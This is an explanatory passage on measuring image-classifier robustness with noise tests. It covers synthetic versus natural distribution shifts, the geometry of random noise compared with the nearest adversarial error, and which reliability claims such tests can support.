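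The table supports both explanations of a flat curve. With 50 noisy rounds, errors on noise damage fell by 29 points and errors on other damage by 5 or 6, so most of the improvement was specific to noise, but some was more general. With 50 rounds of impulse noise, however, the error rate on noise damage stayed at about 75%, while the rate on other damage fell to 42%. Adding noise in training therefore does not guarantee robustness even to noise, perhaps because the strength or type has to match more closely.

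Similar effects appeared much earlier with tabular data. According to Nettleton and colleagues, Ross Quinlan found in 1986 that, at high noise levels, a correct decision tree did worse on noisy data than an imperfect tree built from data with similar noise. A feature that determines the class on clean data may predict it poorly once the feature is noisy, and a tree built from noisy data can account for this. In Nettleton and colleagues' own experiments, adding 10% noise to the training inputs lowered the error rate at 50% test noise by 0.6 to 2.2 points for all four methods.

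To limit this effect, Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C and ask researchers to say if they have done so. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise. But uniform and Gaussian noise have nearly the same effect on a decision that depends about equally on many pixels, so researchers can follow the rule and still train a network on noise very close to the Gaussian noise in the test.

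## What the results can show about reliability

Suppose the classifier in the running example has an error rate of 5% on the clean set and 6% at the highest noise level. Its developers might conclude that it is reliable. Written out, their argument is:

1. The test cases represent the cases the classifier will meet in use.
2. The added noise represents the disturbances it will meet in use.
3. The average error over random noise captures the failures that matter.
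4. The average error stayed low.
5. Therefore the classifier is reliable in use.

The test supports only the statement that the average error stayed low, and only if the scoring procedure works, there are enough test cases and someone set the threshold for "low" before the test. The first three premises need evidence from outside the test, and any of them can be false even when the measured error rate is 6%.

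### Test cases and cases in use

Adding noise to a test set produces more copies of the same cases, not new kinds of case. Suppose 90% of the test cases come from existing customers, with an error rate of 4%, and 10% come from new customers, with an error rate of 14%, so the average is 5%. If new customers make up half of the cases in actual use, the error rate rises to 9% before any noise is added, which is a much larger rise than in the noise test.

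A tester who has recorded which group each case belongs to, and knows the groups' proportions in use, can weight the results to match those proportions. Weighting can't make up for a kind of case that is missing from the test set.

A classifier's error rate can change even when the new test data were carefully collected in the same way as the old. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested networks on ImageNetV2, a set of photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating the process used for the ImageNet test set. All 78 networks with ordinary training were less accurate on the new photographs than on the old ones. People do about equally well on both sets, so the new photographs were not simply harder to recognize.

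But the order of the networks hardly changed. A network's accuracy on the original photographs predicted its accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly, with an r² (the share of the variation explained by a fitted line) of 1.00. The r² was 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. A test set can therefore be good enough for choosing between classifiers even if their error rates are higher in use than on the test set.

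### Synthetic and natural changes

Because accurate networks tend to do well on everything, it is hard to tell whether a noise test predicts anything that the clean error rate does not. Taori and colleagues deal with this by defining

effective robustness = accuracy on the changed data − accuracy expected from the clean accuracy

Effective robustness is a classifier's accuracy on the changed data minus the accuracy expected from its clean accuracy. The expected accuracy comes from a curve fitted to networks with ordinary training. Suppose one classifier's accuracy falls from 80% on clean data to 75% on changed data, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. If ordinary networks with a clean accuracy of 80% usually reach 68% on the changed data, and those with 90% usually reach 80%, then the first classifier has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −4, although the second is slightly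 more accurate on the changed data.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 networks in 213 test conditions. Some conditions used synthetic changes to pictures, including 38 kinds of digital damage such as noise, blur and simulated fog. Others used natural changes, which came from seven sets of unmodified pictures. Robustness to the synthetic changes was at most a weak guide to robustness to the natural ones, and most techniques for making networks robust did not help with natural changes at all.

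The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. On the data sets collected differently from ImageNet, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures had −0.2. These networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

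More recent evidence is more favourable to synthetic tests. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested semantic segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel of a picture. The models had been trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. One test used Cityscapes pictures with the 15 types of damage from ImageNet-C, at the middle severity. The other used ACDC, which contains real photographs of similar streets at night and in rain, snow and fog. The table shows how closely the models' scores on the two tests were correlated.

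| Synthetic damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 types | All ACDC photographs | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

A correlation of 0.76 means that the synthetic scores account for about 58% of the variation in the real ones. For synthetic brightness and real night scenes, the figure is only 7%, which is less surprising because the synthetic damage makes pictures brighter. The look of the damage was a poor guide to how well it predicted real performance. Synthetic snow had the highest correlation even though it doesn't look much like real snow, and synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did.

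Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic damage is a reliable substitute for real conditions when comparing models. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reaches the same conclusion but appears to report the same comparison, so it adds little independent support.

The two main studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Agnihotri and colleagues correlate the models' raw scores without removing the effect of each model's general quality. Suppose every model loses 10 points with synthetic damage and 25 points in real bad weather. The correlation is perfect, but the synthetic test adds no information beyond the clean scores and understates the loss in bad weather by 15 points. A high correlation also supports only a claim about how the models rank. Only three of the 15 types of damage are noise, so the average of 0.76 is weak evidence about a test that uses numerical noise alone.

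Small differences between the noise in a test and the noise in use can greatly change a classifier's error rate. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet pictures with added Gaussian noise. When they added Gaussian noise directly to the test pictures, this network's average error rate was 32.5%, compared with 59.7% for the same kind of network trained without noise. They then tested both networks on the public ImageNet-C files, which contain the same type of noise but are compressed as JPEGs. The noise-trained network's error rate rose to 59.7% and the other's to 63.4%, so the advantage of training with noise shrank from 27 points to 4. At the strongest noise level, compression raised the noise-trained network's error rate from 43% to 90%, although people can hardly see the difference between the compressed and uncompressed pictures.

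Training with noise can also make a classifier worse under other disturbances, as it did for the WideResNet trained with noise in every round. Ford and colleagues compared four networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 images damaged in different ways. One was trained normally, two with Gaussian noise (one up to σ = 0.1, the other up to σ = 0.4), and the fourth with adversarial training, which uses small changes chosen to cause errors. The table gives error rates averaged over five severities.

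| Training | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Fog | Contrast | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41% | 47% | 10% | 8% | 24% |
| Gaussian noise up to 0.1 | 8% | 19% | 29% | 41% | 19% |
| Gaussian noise up to 0.4 | 15% | 16% | 48% | 59% | 25% |
| Adversarial | 17% | 31% | 27% | 23% | 19% |

The network trained with noise up to 0.1 makes a fifth as many errors as the ordinary network on shot noise, but five times as many on low-contrast pictures. A tester who used only noise would choose it and miss this problem. Low contrast shrinks the differences between pixels, and a network that has learned to ignore small differences as noise may ignore these too. A tester who looked only at the average error rate over all types would also miss the problem, because the average fell from 24% to 19%.

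The same thing happened on ImageNet, though the effect was smaller. In the thickest fog, training with noise raised the error rate from 49% to 60%. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) says that classifiers trained to withstand one kind of distortion, such as Gaussian noise, generally tend to fit that kind too closely and do poorly on others.

### Random noise and the nearest error

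Even if the test cases and the noise were perfectly realistic, the premise about averages would be open to a different objection, because random noise rarely produces the small changes that do the most damage.

Imagine moving a test case one step in a random direction. A direction in d dimensions has d components whose squares add up to 1. No component is favoured, so each square is 1/d on average and a typical component is about 1/√d. A random step of length L therefore moves the case only about L/√d towards a given flat boundary, and half of all random steps move it away. If the boundary is at distance m, then

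length of a random step needed to cross ≈ m√d

With d = 10,000, a random step has to be about 100 times longer than the shortest step that crosses the decision boundary to have a real chance of crossing it. Even at that length, most random steps don't cross, as this table shows.

| Length of the random step | Share of steps that cross |
|---|---|
| 10 times the shortest | Practically none |
| 25 times | 0.003% |
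| 50 times | 2.3% |
| 100 times | 16% |
| 200 times | 31% |

These are the values of the flat-boundary formula, Φ(−m/σ), because Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a typical length of σ√d.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that the factor √d holds for flat boundaries and, under the curvature condition described earlier, for curved ones. They also studied partly random disturbances, made by picking k directions at random and then searching for the most harmful combination of them. This lowers the factor from √d to √(d/k). With 10,000 features and 100 random directions, the most harmful combination needs to be only about 10 times as long as the shortest step, even though the search is limited to 1% of the dimensions.

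They checked this prediction on four image networks, with 1,000 pictures for each and k between 1% and 100% of d. On average, the measured lengths were within 10% of the predicted ones. In one demonstration, they restricted the changes to combinations of three short words in various positions and sizes. Words too faint to see made a network misclassify the picture. A disturbance with a regular structure can therefore be far more harmful than independent noise of the same size. In use, such a disturbance might come from a faulty sensor or a watermark, although it would have to line up with a weakness of the classifier by accident.

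In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues tested how often random noise reveals nearby errors. They divided CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a network for each. For every picture, they followed the direction in which the network's loss increases fastest to look for a small change that would cause an error. When they found one, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to a fixed multiple of its size.

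The 2024 journal version of the study adds other collections of pictures. The second column below shows how many test pictures had a small harmful change. The other columns show how many of *those* pictures were misclassified after at least one of the 2,000 random changes. The first three rows are medians over several two-class problems, and the last two are for networks that distinguish 1,000 classes.

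| Pictures | Small harmful change found | Random, 2 times as long | Random, 5 times | Random, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97% | – | – | 1.4% |

An ordinary noise test would find even less because it averages over the draws. A picture that changes class in one of 2,000 draws has an error rate of only 0.05% under that noise.

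Sutton and colleagues also proved an upper limit for a flat boundary at distance m and random changes of length up to L:

probability of crossing ≤ ½ (1 − m²/L²)^(d/2)

For a CIFAR-10 picture, d is 3,072. If L is ten times m, the probability is at most about 1 in 10 million, so by the theorem 2,000 draws should reveal errors in no more than 0.02% of the pictures. The experiment found them in 41%. Either the boundaries were curved, or the search had missed closer errors. The flat-boundary formula would give about 41% if the nearest error were typically at about 60% of the distance the search found.

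Random noise usually fails to reveal instability in high dimensions, but if two classes touch, with no gap between them, it can flip a noticeable share of cases however many features there are. Sutton and colleagues proved this for two half-balls placed face to face. As the number of features, d, grows, a point's typical distance from the flat side and the distance a random step moves it towards that side both shrink in proportion to 1/√d, so their ratio stays about the same. With any fixed gap, the share of flipped cases falls towards zero as d grows, so a classifier with a small safety margin can look completely stable in a noise test.

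### What errors in noise reveal

Ford and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same geometry. Their networks behaved almost as if the boundary were flat, so they expect a network that makes some errors in noise to also have errors close to the original input. On this view, a noise test gives information about the smallest harmful change, provided the noise is strong enough to cause some errors.

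They support this with a theorem that makes no assumption about the classifier. Suppose it misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of a case, where μ is less than one half. Then at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance of

−σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

from an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A classifier can't make errors in Gaussian noise and also keep most noisy inputs far from any error.

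By the theorem, errors in noise prove that other noisy inputs are close to an error, but a test without errors doesn't prove that there are none nearby. Even if the boundary is known to be flat, the evidence accumulates slowly. Finding no errors in 300 draws with σ = 0.1 suggests an error rate below 1%, which would put the boundary at least 0.23 away. Finding none in a million draws, more than 3,000 times as many, raises that minimum distance to 0.45, which is not quite double.

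A classifier can also resist small harmful changes but handle noise poorly. Ford and colleagues examined an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits that resisted small changes to each pixel unusually well. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, its error rate was 22%, compared with 3% for an ordinary network. When noise turned a fifth of the pixels black, the rates were 73% and 19%. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but can't undo large ones.

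Findings also differ on whether adding noise in training helps. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately increased the distance to the nearest error. Sutton and colleagues found that even strong noise in training did little to reduce the number of vulnerable pictures and made the networks much less accurate. The two groups used different networks and measures, so their results may not conflict directly.

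### When the average is enough

The nearest error matters more when someone is looking for it. Spammers can try many versions of a message until one gets through, so the average over random changes is the wrong measure for a spam filter. That average is a reasonable measure for a classifier that reads a thermometer, because no one chooses the thermometer's electronic noise to mislead it.

Scher and Trügler argue that the distance to the nearest error can be misleading when disturbances are accidental. Suppose case A is 0.5 from the boundary along a feature that the instrument records exactly, and case B is 1 from the boundary along a feature with a measurement error of σ = 1. Measurement error never changes the decision on A, even though A is closer to the boundary, but it has a 16% chance of changing the decision on B.

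Scher and Trügler's measure is the probability that a realistic disturbance changes the decision. An insurer might use it to show a rejected customer that slightly different data would have led to the same decision, and to send less stable decisions to a person for review. The measure needs a separate model of the disturbances for each application, and sometimes for each case. Calculating it also relies on random sampling, which they consider suitable only for inputs with few features.

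Even without an attacker, an average can hide important failures. If noise causes an error in 0.1% of decisions and a camera makes 1,000 decisions about the same object, each with fresh noise, the chance of at least one error is 63%. One error hardly matters if the system follows the majority of its decisions, but it does if a single wrong decision can trigger an emergency stop. Many pictures can have error rates this high. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested a network with noise of σ = 0.1, about 40% of the test pictures had an error rate of at least 0.1%.

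Natural changes can also happen to be ones that a network handles badly. In one test, Taori and colleagues took groups of neighbouring video frames that look much the same to people and scored each network on its worst frame in each group. Networks with adversarial training lost less accuracy than expected, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on the other. This suggests that resistance to deliberately harmful changes helps somewhat against natural ones.

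However, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on these worst frames by 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second, compared with the same network trained without it. The networks lost so much accuracy on ordinary frames that they did worse on the difficult ones too.

### Claims that the results can support

A noise test can show that one classifier makes fewer errors than another under a stated disturbance. For example, a tester might report that "on these 1,000 cases, with independent Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 on every scaled feature, A makes fewer errors than B." This claim needs no assumption about how the classifiers will be used. But it is no reason to prefer A in fog, which lowers contrast, since the networks that did best with noise did worst with low contrast. The tester should also give the error rates without noise, so that readers can see whether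 A handles noise better or is simply more accurate to begin with.

Noise tests are more useful for finding fragile classifiers than for certifying robust ones. If a classifier often fails under noise weaker than its own sensor produces, it is unlikely to be reliable with that sensor. A pass is weaker evidence. Suppose half of all classifiers are fragile, and 60% of the fragile ones and 5% of the others fail a noise test. A classifier that fails then has about a 92% chance of being fragile, while one that passes still has about a 30% chance.

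Ford and colleagues tested several published defences against adversarial changes, including image compression and random resizing. Other researchers had already shown that these defences didn't work and only made harmful changes harder to find. None of them reduced the error rate in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test could have raised doubts about them at the start. A defence that passed would still have needed a direct search for harmful changes.

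The tester can also compare successive versions of the same classifier, ideally by storing the noisy inputs and giving every version the same ones. If the old version has an error rate of 5% on the clean set and 9% with noise, and the new version has 5% and 14%, the classifier has changed in a way that the clean set didn't reveal. The noise need not be realistic, since the aim is to detect a change and then find its cause. But the stored set should include several kinds of disturbance. A developer who switched from ordinary training to training with noise would see a large improvement on noisy pictures, but would miss the fivefold increase in errors on low-contrast pictures if the set had none. The stored inputs must also stay out of the training data, or a new version may improve only on them.

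An estimate of the failure rate in use is the most ambitious of these claims, because it requires measurements from the field. Suppose records from the sensors show how often each noise level occurs. The earlier formula for a mix of clean and noisy cases then extends to several levels, where level j occurs in a share t_j of cases and has an error rate of e_j:

expected error rate in use = t₁e₁ + t₂e₂ + …

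The sign rule from the example with class centres at −1 and +1 has error rates of 2.5% at σ = 0.1, 7.9% at σ = 0.5 and 18.6% at σ = 1. If these levels occur in 70%, 25% and 5% of cases, the expected error rate is 4.7%. If the sensors age and these shares become 60%, 25% and 15%, the expected error rate rises to 6.3%, although the classifier has not changed.

This estimate is reliable only if the test cases are a fair sample of the cases in use and the noise reproduces how errors in different features are correlated and how they depend on the input. It also covers only the measured disturbances, and Scher and Trügler warn that those in use may differ from the modelled ones. A tester can check for this by establishing the right answers for a random sample of cases in use and comparing the observed error rate with the estimate. If the estimate was 4.7% and the classifier gets 90 of 1,000 such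 cases wrong, chance is not a plausible explanation, so either the cases or the disturbances differ from those in the test.
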